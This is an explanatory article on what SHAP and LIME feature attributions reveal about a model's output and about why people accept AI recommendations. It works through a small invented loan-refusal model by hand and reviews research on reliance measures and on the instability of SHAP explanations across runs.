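# What SHAP and LIME can and cannot explain about why people accept AI recommendations

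## Three questions about one AI recommendation

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining a single output of a predictive model. Both produce a feature attribution, which is a list of numbers for how much each input contributed to the output. These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that software computes them after training by querying or analysing a model that was not designed to be interpretable. Designers of decision tools often show the numbers beside an AI recommendation, hoping people will accept good advice and reject bad advice.

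Suppose a bank uses a predictive model to screen loan applications. Based on an applicant's income, debts and payment history, the model recommends refusing the loan, and the loan officer refuses it. Someone who reviews the file later could ask three questions. Why did the model recommend refusal? Was the recommendation right, that is, would the applicant have failed to repay? And why did the officer follow it?

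The model and its inputs determine the output, so an analyst could explain it without learning what happened to the applicant. Whether the output was right depends on the applicant and her finances. If the bank refused her the loan, it may never find out whether she would have repaid it. Why the officer accepted the recommendation depends on his own reasoning and circumstances. The chart may have persuaded him, or he may have reached the same view from the file before he looked at the screen. He may also have accepted it because he had forty files left and a manager who queries every override.

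Applied to the credit model, SHAP and LIME address only why the model produced its output, not whether the output is correct. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this distinction. Let f be the function that maps each applicant X to the true outcome, and let g be the model, which maps each applicant to a prediction. The model's error is a third function, z, which equals 1 where f and g differ and 0 where they agree. Most explanation methods use only g. Chen and colleagues argue that such an explanation may improve a person's understanding of g, but cannot improve their understanding of f or z without assumptions about what the person already knows about the task. By their account, a loan officer mainly wants to understand f. A loan applicant may care more about g, and especially about z, because she wants grounds for an appeal.

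The condition about prior knowledge is important. Suppose the attribution chart shows that a large debt drove the refusal, and the officer knows that the applicant cleared that debt last week. He can now conclude that the output is probably wrong, because he knows something the chart does not contain. An officer without such knowledge has nothing to check the chart against. In experiments that Chen and colleagues ran alongside the theory, participants agreed with the model's predictions more often when the researchers had removed the cues that people's intuitions could work on, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions. The researchers say that these experiments do not directly establish the theorems. They also acknowledge that a person's intuitions can be mistaken, in which case a match is no evidence that the prediction is correct.

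A SHAP ranking describes a particular model, so different models trained on the same patients can produce different rankings. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of model to distinguish people who had had a heart attack from people who had not, and ranked the variables with SHAP. All four models used the same patients and the same ten variables, and they were about equally accurate, but body mass index ranked third in one, seventh in another and last in the other two.

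### Where the methods came from

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near one case and reports the simple model's coefficients. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that LIME and five other methods share one mathematical form. They also proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. A player's Shapley value is their contribution to a joint result, averaged over every order in which the players could join. In SHAP, the inputs are the players, and their values add up to the difference between the model's actual output and a base value, which is the prediction one would make without knowing any of the inputs.

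Both teams had in mind models that even specialists struggle to read, such as deep neural networks and ensembles, which combine many smaller models. In practice, Salih and colleagues report, people use SHAP and LIME particularly with tabular data, the rows and columns of a loan book or a patient register. The two also led a comparison of ten explanation tools by GitHub stars, a count of the programmers who have bookmarked a piece of software. (Stars are a rough guide. They show what developers like, and little about what loan officers look at.)

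DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation the same year. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, credit the programme with moving post-hoc methods into the mainstream and the regulation with making explanation a matter of compliance. Although they criticise the field severely, they accept DARPA's statement that the programme's central objective was users' trust.

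Lundberg and Lee say in half a sentence that a correct interpretation of a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust". Ribeiro and colleagues argue at more length that attributions help people decide when to trust a prediction. They distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed, and they hold that people who trust neither will not use the system. In their example, a doctor's software predicts that a patient has flu. LIME shows that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it. Because the doctor knows medicine, she can compare those reasons with her own and accept or reject the prediction. Chen and colleagues later found that attributions can help with this decision only through such prior knowledge.

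In the same passage, Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations can raise people's acceptance of movie recommendations. That is a different benefit, because an explanation that raises acceptance of all recommendations doesn't help the doctor identify the wrong diagnosis.

Their evidence is also stronger for models than for single predictions. To test whether LIME helps people judge one prediction, the researchers used simulated users. They randomly labelled a quarter of the inputs untrustworthy and programmed the users to discount them. LIME did better than the alternatives, but a real doctor or loan officer may not know which inputs to distrust. The tests with human participants concerned whole models. In the best known, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, then showed ten of its predictions to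 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the 27 trusted the model before seeing LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This demonstrates well that an attribution can expose a faulty model to people who can recognise a fault, but it doesn't test whether an attribution helps a loan officer judge one recommendation about one applicant.

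### Trust, acceptance and appropriate reliance

An AI recommendation can be advice on a decision, such as the refusal above, a diagnosis or a price estimate. It can also be an item that a recommender system suggests, such as a film on Netflix or a song on Spotify. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) lists both among the decisions that machine learning now shapes. Some fact, known or not, usually makes advice on a decision right or wrong. Accepting a film suggestion means watching the film, and the viewer largely decides whether the suggestion was right.

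Stated trust is the attitude people report toward a system, usually by rating how much they agree with a set of statements. Acceptance is following a recommendation, and researchers measure it by watching what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, makes the same distinction between a subjective attitude and an observable behaviour. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, as when the officer turns away someone who would have repaid. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right.

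A questionnaire score cannot replace any of the behavioural measures. Trust is a general impression of a system, while acceptance happens case by case and has other causes. An officer may distrust the model and follow it because bank policy leaves him little choice, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with him. Questionnaires can still be sound measures of trust. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that scores on the 12-item *Trust in Automation* questionnaire and its three-item version both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and that the short version predicted people's intention to rely on it. But intention is also self-reported, and self-reports are only loosely linked to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores for subjective reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often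 participants followed the AI's advice. Even a perfect link would show only that people who trust a system more accept more of its recommendations, not that they accept the right ones.

Acceptance rates have the same gap. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. For some participants the chatbot always argued for the correct answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the correct chatbot 67 per cent of the time and the wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, so participants followed the wrong chatbot no less often than the correct one. The study used conversations with a language model rather than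 SHAP or LIME charts, but a loan officer who never hears what happened to refused applicants works in conditions closer to those without feedback.

An officer who would have refused anyway counts as having "accepted" a recommendation to refuse, even though it didn't affect the decision. Researchers therefore often use the judge-advisor design from psychology, in which a person decides, sees the advice and then decides again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that uses both decisions and keeps only the cases in which the person's first decision was right and the advice was wrong, or the reverse.

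| First decision | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first decision | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first decision | Incorrect self-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first decisions that people correct when the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first decisions that they keep when the advice is wrong. A study has to report both because an officer who accepts all advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance.

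The scheme leaves out cases in which the officer and the model make the same mistake. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis found in about as many studies, uses only the advice and the final decision, so it counts a shared mistake as overreliance. Two teams could therefore publish different rates of overreliance from the same data without either making an error.

### Weight of advice

For estimates on a numerical scale, researchers can measure how far a person moves as well as whether they move. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

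weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say the officer expects an applicant to miss 2 monthly payments over the life of a loan. The model predicts 6, and the officer settles on 5. He has moved his estimate by 3 of the 4 payments that separated it from the model's, so his weight of advice is 3/4, or 0.75. A value of 0 means he ignored the prediction, and 1 means he adopted it. A choice between granting and refusing a loan has no intermediate values, so studies instead count how often people switch to the advice, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes.

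Comparing the final answer with a first estimate is more informative than only checking how close the final answer is to the advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues point out that a person may end up near the model's prediction because they moved a long way toward it or because they started there. Their experiment on apartment prices also shows that the first estimate has to be collected carefully. In a pilot, they asked for it one apartment at a time, when participants were already familiar with the model's earlier predictions. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model began to make first estimates close to a prediction they had not yet seen. In the full experiment, the researchers collected all twelve first estimates before mentioning the model.

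The ratio has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. It becomes unstable when the two are close, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes. For example, an officer who starts at 5.9, sees a prediction of 6 and ends at 5 gets a weight of −9. Negative values mean that someone moved away from the advice, and values above 1 mean that they overshot it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues take absolute values, so a step away from the advice counts the same as a step towards it. Averages can also mislead, since a mean of 0.5 could come from everyone going halfway or from half the people going all the way and the rest not moving. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) deals with this by first reporting how often people changed their answer, and then the weight of advice among those who did.

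None of these refinements takes the actual outcome into account. If the applicant in the example misses 6 payments, the officer reduced his error from 4 payments to 1 by moving toward the model's prediction. If she misses 2, his first estimate was exactly right and the same move made it wrong by 3. His weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases, so an experimenter who wants to know whether an explanation helped him also has to record the number of missed payments.

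## A loan refusal explained by LIME and by SHAP

An invented credit model with three inputs is small enough to explain by hand. The inputs are warning signs: a missed payment (M), low savings (S) and a large loan (L). The refused applicant has all three, and the model predicts that her risk of default is 0.80. Each sign is either present or absent, so the model can make only eight predictions.

| Signs present | Predicted risk |
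|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| M | 0.40 |
| S | 0.30 |
| L | 0.20 |
| M and S | 0.70 |
| M and L | 0.50 |
| S and L | 0.30 |
| M, S and L | 0.80 |

The model predicts a risk of 0.20 for an application with no warning signs, which leaves a rise of 0.60 to explain. This rise is hard to divide among the signs because they reinforce each other. A large loan adds 0.10 to the risk, but only if there is also a missed payment. A missed payment adds 0.20 to an application with no other signs and 0.50 to one with low savings and a large loan. Any single number for the missed payment is therefore an average, and SHAP and LIME calculate that average differently.

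### Shapley values for the three signs

SHAP starts with an application with none of the three signs, adds them one at a time, and records how much the predicted risk rises at each step. Its value for each sign is the average rise across all six possible orders.

| Order | Rise from M | Rise from S | Rise from L |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, S, L | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| M, L, S | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
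| S, M, L | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| S, L, M | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| L, M, S | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| L, S, M | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The bottom row contains the Shapley values. Every order ends at 0.80, so each row adds up to 0.60, and so do the averages.

The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A) ]

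Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, n is the number of inputs, and v(A) is the predicted risk when only the signs in A are present. The sum runs over every set A that leaves out i, including the empty set. |A| is the number of signs in A, and the exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all orders in which exactly the members of A come before i. The second bracket is the rise in predicted risk from adding i to A.

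The missed payment comes first in two of the six orders, so its rise from a clean application has a weight of 1/3. It comes last in two others, which gives another 1/3. In one order it follows low savings alone and in one it follows the large loan alone, and each of these has a weight of 1/6. The three calculations are:

- M: 1/3 × 0.20 + 1/6 × 0.40 + 1/6 × 0.30 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.35
- S: 1/3 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.30 + 1/6 × 0.10 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.20
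- L: 1/3 × 0.00 + 1/6 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.00 + 1/3 × 0.10 = 0.05

A theorem that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 justifies averaging in this way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that only one way of dividing a joint result satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole, here 0.60. Symmetry requires equal shares for two inputs that add the same amount to every set they could join. The null player axiom requires a share of zero for an input that never changes the prediction. Linearity requires that if one model's output is the sum of two others', its attributions are the sums of theirs.

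The loan model illustrates the proof, because its rise above 0.20 breaks into four parts. The model adds 0.20 for a missed payment and 0.10 for low savings. It adds a further 0.20 when those two occur together, and a further 0.10 when a missed payment occurs with a large loan. The size of the loan never affects the joint 0.20 for a missed payment and low savings, so the loan is a null player and gets none of it. The missed payment and low savings are interchangeable in that part, so symmetry and efficiency give them 0.10 each. In the same way, the missed payment and the large loan get 0.05 each of their joint 0.10. Linearity lets us add the parts, giving 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35 for the missed payment, 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 for low savings and 0.05 for the loan.

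The equal split is the step most open to argument. No fact about lending requires that low savings get half the blame for a risk that arises only in combination with a missed payment. The split is a rule of fairness, though people seem to find it natural. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 online participants a tiny model of disease risk in which a person's cough and fever together raised the risk from 20 to 80. When asked to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms, participants most commonly divided them equally. But they could see the whole model, which a loan officer can't.

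Lundberg and Lee derive the Shapley value from a different set of properties. One is consistency, which requires that if a model changes so that an input contributes more, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall. Lundberg and colleagues showed in 2018 that several standard importance scores for tree models violate this property. When they changed a disease model to rely more on cough, these scores for cough went down.

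### Filling in absent inputs

The hand calculation took for granted that a sign can be absent. Most real models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP has to put something in its place. The usual solution is to keep the applicant's own values for the inputs in A, take the remaining values from a row of background data, and run the model on the mixture. The software repeats this for every background row and averages the predictions:

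v(A) = average over background rows z of the model's prediction for (applicant's values in A, z's values elsewhere)

In the loan example, the background was in effect one applicant with no warning signs. Suppose the bank instead uses earlier refusals, and that all those applicants had missed a payment but had good savings and wanted small loans. The base value is now 0.40, the model's prediction for them. Replacing our applicant's missed payment with theirs does not change the prediction, so M gets 0. Low savings get 0.30 and the large loan gets 0.10, which add up to the rise from 0.40 to 0.80.

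The model, the applicant and the prediction are the same as before, yet the input that had the largest attribution now has the smallest. Both calculations are correct, but one compares her with an applicant with a clean record and the other with people who had also missed payments. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) make this point about real SHAP software in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. Different backgrounds define different target values, so two sets of attributions can differ without either being a poor estimate. They used 100 background rows, which they say is also the common choice in SHAP's official tutorials. Sarpong and Commey extend the point to all feature-attribution methods, concluding that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They want researchers to report the reference used for the comparison along with the chart.

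An analyst can also define v(A) as the model's average prediction over people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in A. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with this conditional average, but it is hard to estimate, so they offer the simpler method of mixing her values with anyone's as an approximation that assumes the inputs are independent. The two definitions can give different attributions when inputs are correlated.

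### From eight combinations to millions

Each added input doubles the number of combinations, from eight with three inputs to 1,024 with ten and more than a million with twenty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about twenty inputs, and a credit file can easily hold more. The model must also run once per background row for every combination. Hwang and colleagues report that explaining 9,000 cases from a credit dataset with ten inputs, using 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per applicant.

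KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, turns the calculation into a regression. It fits a formula of this kind to the model's predictions:

predicted risk ≈ φ₀ + φ_M × M + φ_S × S + φ_L × L

M, S and L equal 1 when the sign is present and 0 when it is absent. An ordinary regression would choose the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. KernelSHAP gives each combination's squared error a weight:

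weight of A = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |A|) × |A| × (n − |A|) ]

C(n, |A|) is the number of sets the same size as A. For the empty set and the full set, the weight formula divides by zero. The weight is therefore infinite, and the fitted formula must match the model exactly for those two sets. In the loan example, it has to give 0.20 for a clean application and 0.80 for the refused one. The six combinations in between all have a weight of 1/3, and the best fit gives the three inputs coefficients of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05. The weights become uneven with more inputs. With ten, a set with one member has 70 times the weight of a set with five.

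Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns the exact Shapley values when it covers every combination. In practice, it has the advantage of also working on a sample of combinations, but the result is then an estimate, which can change from one sample to the next. In their tests, it needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy.

TreeSHAP avoids sampling, but it works only for models made of decision trees. A decision tree tests the applicant's inputs one at a time, and each result determines which branch to follow until the path ends at a leaf, which gives the prediction. TreeSHAP can still compute a prediction when an input is absent. It follows the applicant's branch at tests of known inputs, but at a test of an absent input it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way.

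Repeating this for every combination would still take exponential time. The algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018 goes down each tree once and tracks the proportion of all combinations that would reach each branch. It keeps a separate tally for each size of combination, because the Shapley weights depend on size. The running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the trees' depth, instead of doubling with each input. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

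Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, emphasize that these values have no sampling noise. They estimate that a general-purpose method would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce comparably stable attributions for one of their datasets, on kidney disease. But TreeSHAP is exact only for the chosen definition of v(A). By default it uses the branch proportions described above, but it can also treat the inputs as independent. Two analysts who chose different definitions could therefore report different exact SHAP values for the same refusal.

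### LIME's straight line

LIME approaches the refusal by asking how the model behaves for applications similar to this one. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the simple model h that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

Σ w(z) × [ v(z) − h(z) ]² + Ω(h)

Each z is a variation on the application, v(z) is the complex model's prediction for it, and h(z) is the simple model's. The weight w(z) is larger for variations closer to the real application, so the sum measures how badly h imitates the complex model nearby. Ω(h) penalizes complexity in h. In their implementation, h is a linear formula like KernelSHAP's, and the penalty is a strict limit on how many inputs the formula may include.

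The software works in four steps:

1. It perturbs the application by switching off randomly chosen signs, and does this many times.
2. It queries the complex model for a prediction on each variation.
3. It weights each variation by its closeness to the real application.
4. It fits the linear formula to the weighted predictions and reports the coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variations to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. (Salih and colleagues describe LIME as much faster than SHAP, especially for tree models. That is hard to square with TreeSHAP's 0.08 seconds, even allowing for different machines.)

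There are only eight possible applications, so a simplified LIME can query the model on all of them instead of sampling. It can give each application a weight of (1/3)ᵏ, where k is the number of signs switched off. The real application then has a weight of 1, one with two of the three signs has 1/3, one with a single sign has 1/9, and one with none has 1/27. These weights are a special case of those Ribeiro and colleagues use, which fall exponentially with squared distance at a rate that depends on a width setting.

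LIME's weight shrinks by the same factor for each absent sign, so the regression coefficient for M is a weighted average of the four rises that the missed payment can cause. SHAP averages the same four rises with different weights.

| Other signs present | Rise from adding M | Weight in SHAP | Weight in LIME, (1/3)ᵏ | Weight in LIME, all equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1/3 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
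| S | 0.40 | 1/6 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| L | 0.30 | 1/6 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| S and L | 0.50 | 1/3 | 9/16 | 1/4 |
| Weighted average | | 0.35 | 0.425 | 0.35 |

The same method gives 0.25 for low savings and 0.075 for the large loan. All three coefficients are higher than the Shapley values because this version of LIME gives most weight to applications that resemble the refused one, where the signs appear together and reinforce each other.

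The coefficients add up to 0.75, although the model's prediction rose by only 0.60. LIME does not require these to match. The complete formula is about 0.03 + 0.425 M + 0.25 S + 0.075 L, which gives 0.78 for the refused applicant, close to the model's 0.80. For a clean application it gives 0.03, while the model predicts 0.20. This large error has little effect on the regression's fit because the clean application has so little weight.

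A different neighbourhood setting gives a different explanation of the same refusal:

| Weight factor for each absent sign | M | S | L | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all eight count equally) | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.425 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Close to 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With equal weights, LIME's coefficients equal the Shapley values in this example only because no part of the risk depends on all three signs at once. If the model added another 0.12 to the risk when all three signs were present, SHAP would attribute 0.04 of it to each sign, and equally weighted LIME would attribute 0.03 to each.

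Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb. Because those weights don't in general recover the Shapley values, they argue, LIME must violate either consistency or the requirement that the explanation match the model's output. This is a good reason to prefer SHAP for dividing a total among the signs, but a weaker one if the officer wants to know how the prediction would change without one of them. Removing the missed payment from this application lowers the predicted risk from 0.80 to 0.30, and LIME with a very narrow neighbourhood gives exactly this difference of 0.50.

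Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may be unfaithful to the model if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, and they suggest showing the user an estimate of how well the formula fits. This would help users spot a bad explanation, but it wouldn't determine which neighbourhood to use. In the loan example, the formula accounts for 96 per cent of the weighted variation in the predictions when the factor is 1/3, and for 93 per cent when all weights are equal. Both versions fit well, but their values for the missed payment differ by 0.075.

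If the designer sets the complexity limit to two inputs, LIME drops the large loan from the chart and leaves the other two coefficients unchanged. The officer would then see no sign that the large loan affected the prediction, although the applicant's predicted risk would have been 0.70 without it.

### Reading the numbers

The officer can conclude from the SHAP values that the missed payment accounts for 0.35 of the 0.60 rise in this model's prediction over a clean application, averaged over the orders in which the signs could appear. He can conclude from the LIME coefficients that a simple formula imitating the model near this application changes by 0.425 when the missed payment is present. Either way, he learns that the payment record counted most and the size of the loan least, which is useful information about the model provided he also knows SHAP's background or LIME's neighbourhood.

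Without the missed payment, her predicted risk would fall by 0.50, as the table of predictions shows, not by the attributed 0.35. The attribution also doesn't show that an applicant who catches up on her payments becomes less likely to default. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions can support conclusions about causes only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers seldom state and which seldom hold.

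One number per input also hides how the inputs work together. The model penalizes a large loan only when the applicant has also missed a payment, but an officer who sees 0.05 beside the large loan may reasonably take it for a small penalty on all large loans. Lundberg and colleagues address this with SHAP interaction values, which separate each input's own effect from the effects of pairs. For this refusal, the values would be 0.20 for the missed payment alone, 0.10 for low savings alone and zero for the large loan alone. The joint effect would be 0.20 for the missed payment and low savings, and 0.10 for the missed payment and the large loan. This describes the model much better, but it uses five numbers for three inputs, and twenty inputs would have 190 pairs.

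Salih and colleagues advise people to pay attention to the order of SHAP's features, not their scores. This is partly good advice for the loan. The order M, S, L stays the same at every neighbourhood setting in the table above, while the scores change considerably. But changing the background moved the missed payment from first place to last.

### The makers' case

The developers of SHAP and LIME wanted such numbers for practical reasons. LIME and KernelSHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they produce the same kind of chart for a neural network as for a forest of decision trees. A bank could replace its credit model and keep using the same kind of chart. Ribeiro and colleagues add that a common format lets people compare candidate models, including kinds not yet invented.

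A LIME explanation can reveal problems that accuracy scores miss. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right 94 per cent of the time on held-back messages from the same collection. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed words such as "Posting", which belongs to the message header. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, which had no such headers, the classifier's accuracy was only 57 per cent. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell to 89 per cent on the held-back messages but rose to 69 per cent on the web pages.

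Someone who knows the subject can spot an implausible input of this kind without understanding the model. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A doctor would see at once that the number has no medical bearing on the diagnosis. A bank's equivalent might be an application number that predicts default because one branch entered its worst loans last.

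People can also use the charts to improve a model. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked online workers with no training in machine learning to use LIME's explanations of the worse classifier to choose words to remove. The researchers then retrained the classifier without those words and showed the new explanations to other workers. After three rounds, the models did much better on the web pages. The work took about eleven minutes of worker time per classifier in total.

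Lundberg and colleagues, who developed TreeSHAP, had a hospital model that predicted how long a procedure would take, and they used attributions to identify the inputs that were making its performance worse over time. Their software can attribute a model's error as well as its prediction. Attributing the error comes closer to showing whether an output is right, but only because the hospital eventually learns how long each procedure took.

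Later critics have doubted that even specialists use the tools so carefully. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists misused explanations from tools like SHAP and relied on them too heavily. He concludes that adopting current methods may be worse than doing without them. This conclusion is stronger than the debugging examples support, since the workers who removed misleading words improved the classifier.

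The best-known example of debugging with LIME is the husky-and-wolf demonstration of 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues made a classifier rely on snow by training it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal. The graduate students saw ten predictions, including two mistakes, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow.

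Most students mentioned the snow after seeing LIME's explanations, but nearly half had already suspected it. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without an explanation, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to LIME.

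## The same refusal explained twice

A neural network gave one applicant in the German Credit dataset a 94 per cent probability of being a bad credit risk. When Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP on this prediction, one run ranked credit amount, existing credits and loan length highest, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. The two lists had no input in common, although the model, applicant and prediction were the same.

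Hwang and colleagues call this explanation multiplicity, meaning that repeated runs of one method give substantially different explanations of the same case. They ran SHAP five times for this applicant:

| Input | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
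| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Length of loan | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

Existing credits had almost no effect in most runs but had the second-largest effect in one. A loan officer who saw only that run would have thought they were a main reason for the refusal.

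This applicant is an extreme case. No input ranked among her top three in more than three of the five runs, whereas for the median applicant in the same dataset, three inputs each ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

### Where the variation comes from

Four things can change the attributions for the same applicant:

- **Sampling inside the explainer.** KernelSHAP tries only some combinations of inputs when there are too many to try them all, and LIME generates random variations on the case.
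- **Background data.** SHAP's background rows may differ by chance, or because the analyst chose a different comparison group.
- **Retraining.** A new training run can produce a model that is just as accurate but uses the inputs differently.
- **Choice of method.** SHAP and LIME average the model's behaviour in different ways.

Random sampling of combinations, variations or rows is the only source of noise in the usual sense, and more computation can reduce that noise. Retraining changes the model that the chart describes, and using a different comparison group or method changes what the chart measures.

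In the invented loan model, the random draw of background rows can change which input has the largest attribution. Suppose 30 per cent of the bank's past applicants had missed a payment but had no other warning sign, and the rest had clean records. Each attribution is then a weighted average of the values calculated earlier for the two kinds of background. The missed payment gets 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.245, and low savings get 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.230.

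If the software draws 100 of these applicants at random as its background, low savings rank first whenever 34 or more of them had missed a payment. That happens in about 22 per cent of draws, so the top-ranked input would differ between two runs about a third of the time. But with exactly 34 such applicants, the attributions are 0.231 for the missed payment and 0.234 for low savings, and neither has changed by more than 0.014.

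### How often the leading reason changes

Hwang and colleagues tested this on four datasets: German Credit, the larger Give Me Some Credit, one on diabetes and one on income. They trained five types of model on each: a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees and two neural networks, one of which was FT-Transformer, an adaptation of the transformer architecture to tables. For each test case, they ran SHAP five times with 100 background rows and compared all ten pairs of runs. They also retrained models while keeping the explainer's settings fixed.

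The results for FT-Transformer differed greatly between datasets. In the table, "improved sampling" means Compress Then Explain, a method that picks 100 rows that together resemble the full training data.

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with different leading inputs, random rows | The same, improved sampling | Cases in which the five runs did not all agree, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4.4% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
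| Diabetes | 5.9% | 7.3% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 42.9% | 32.0% | 67.7% |

On German Credit and Diabetes, the input with the largest average attribution ranked first in about 96 to 97 per cent of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, it ranked first in 70 per cent of runs with random rows and 80 per cent with improved sampling. An officer could therefore usually rely on a single run to identify the main reason on German Credit, but not on Give Me Some Credit.

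The datasets also differ in where the noise comes from. Give Me Some Credit has ten inputs and so 1,024 combinations. KernelSHAP tried them all, so the disagreement probably comes from the sampling of background rows. German Credit has 16 inputs and 65,536 combinations, of which KernelSHAP tried at most 1,024. The researchers could not fix the random seed that selects those combinations, so the German Credit results include noise from sampling both the background rows and the combinations.

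FT-Transformer had the highest rates of change among the five models with random rows. But Hwang and colleagues found some disagreement in the top three for every type of model on Give Me Some Credit. In their test on a heart dataset with 278 inputs, the top three differed in roughly four out of five pairs of runs.

### Small distances and different rankings

Analysts often measure stability by treating two explanations as lists of numbers and calculating the distance between them. They square the change in each attribution, add up the squares and take the square root. In the loan example, replacing the full background with the draw that contains 34 missed payments changes the leading reason, even though the distance is only about 0.015. Rankings depend on the gaps between attributions, so a small change can reverse the order of two attributions that are close together.

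Hwang and colleagues compared the distances with a cutoff taken from randomly generated attributions. With 100 background rows, the share of pairs above the cutoff rounded to 0 per cent for every dataset and model. Yet on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the three highest-ranked inputs differed in 10 to 65 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and on which of three methods the researchers used to sample the rows.

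The contrast is partly due to a generous cutoff. The study's formula gives a cutoff of about 0.125 for Give Me Some Credit, while explanations with random background rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from explanations with the full training data. The ranking result doesn't depend on this cutoff, because replacing a single input in the top three counted as a change. Someone who reads the chart as a short list of reasons would notice that replacement, however small the distance between the two explanations.

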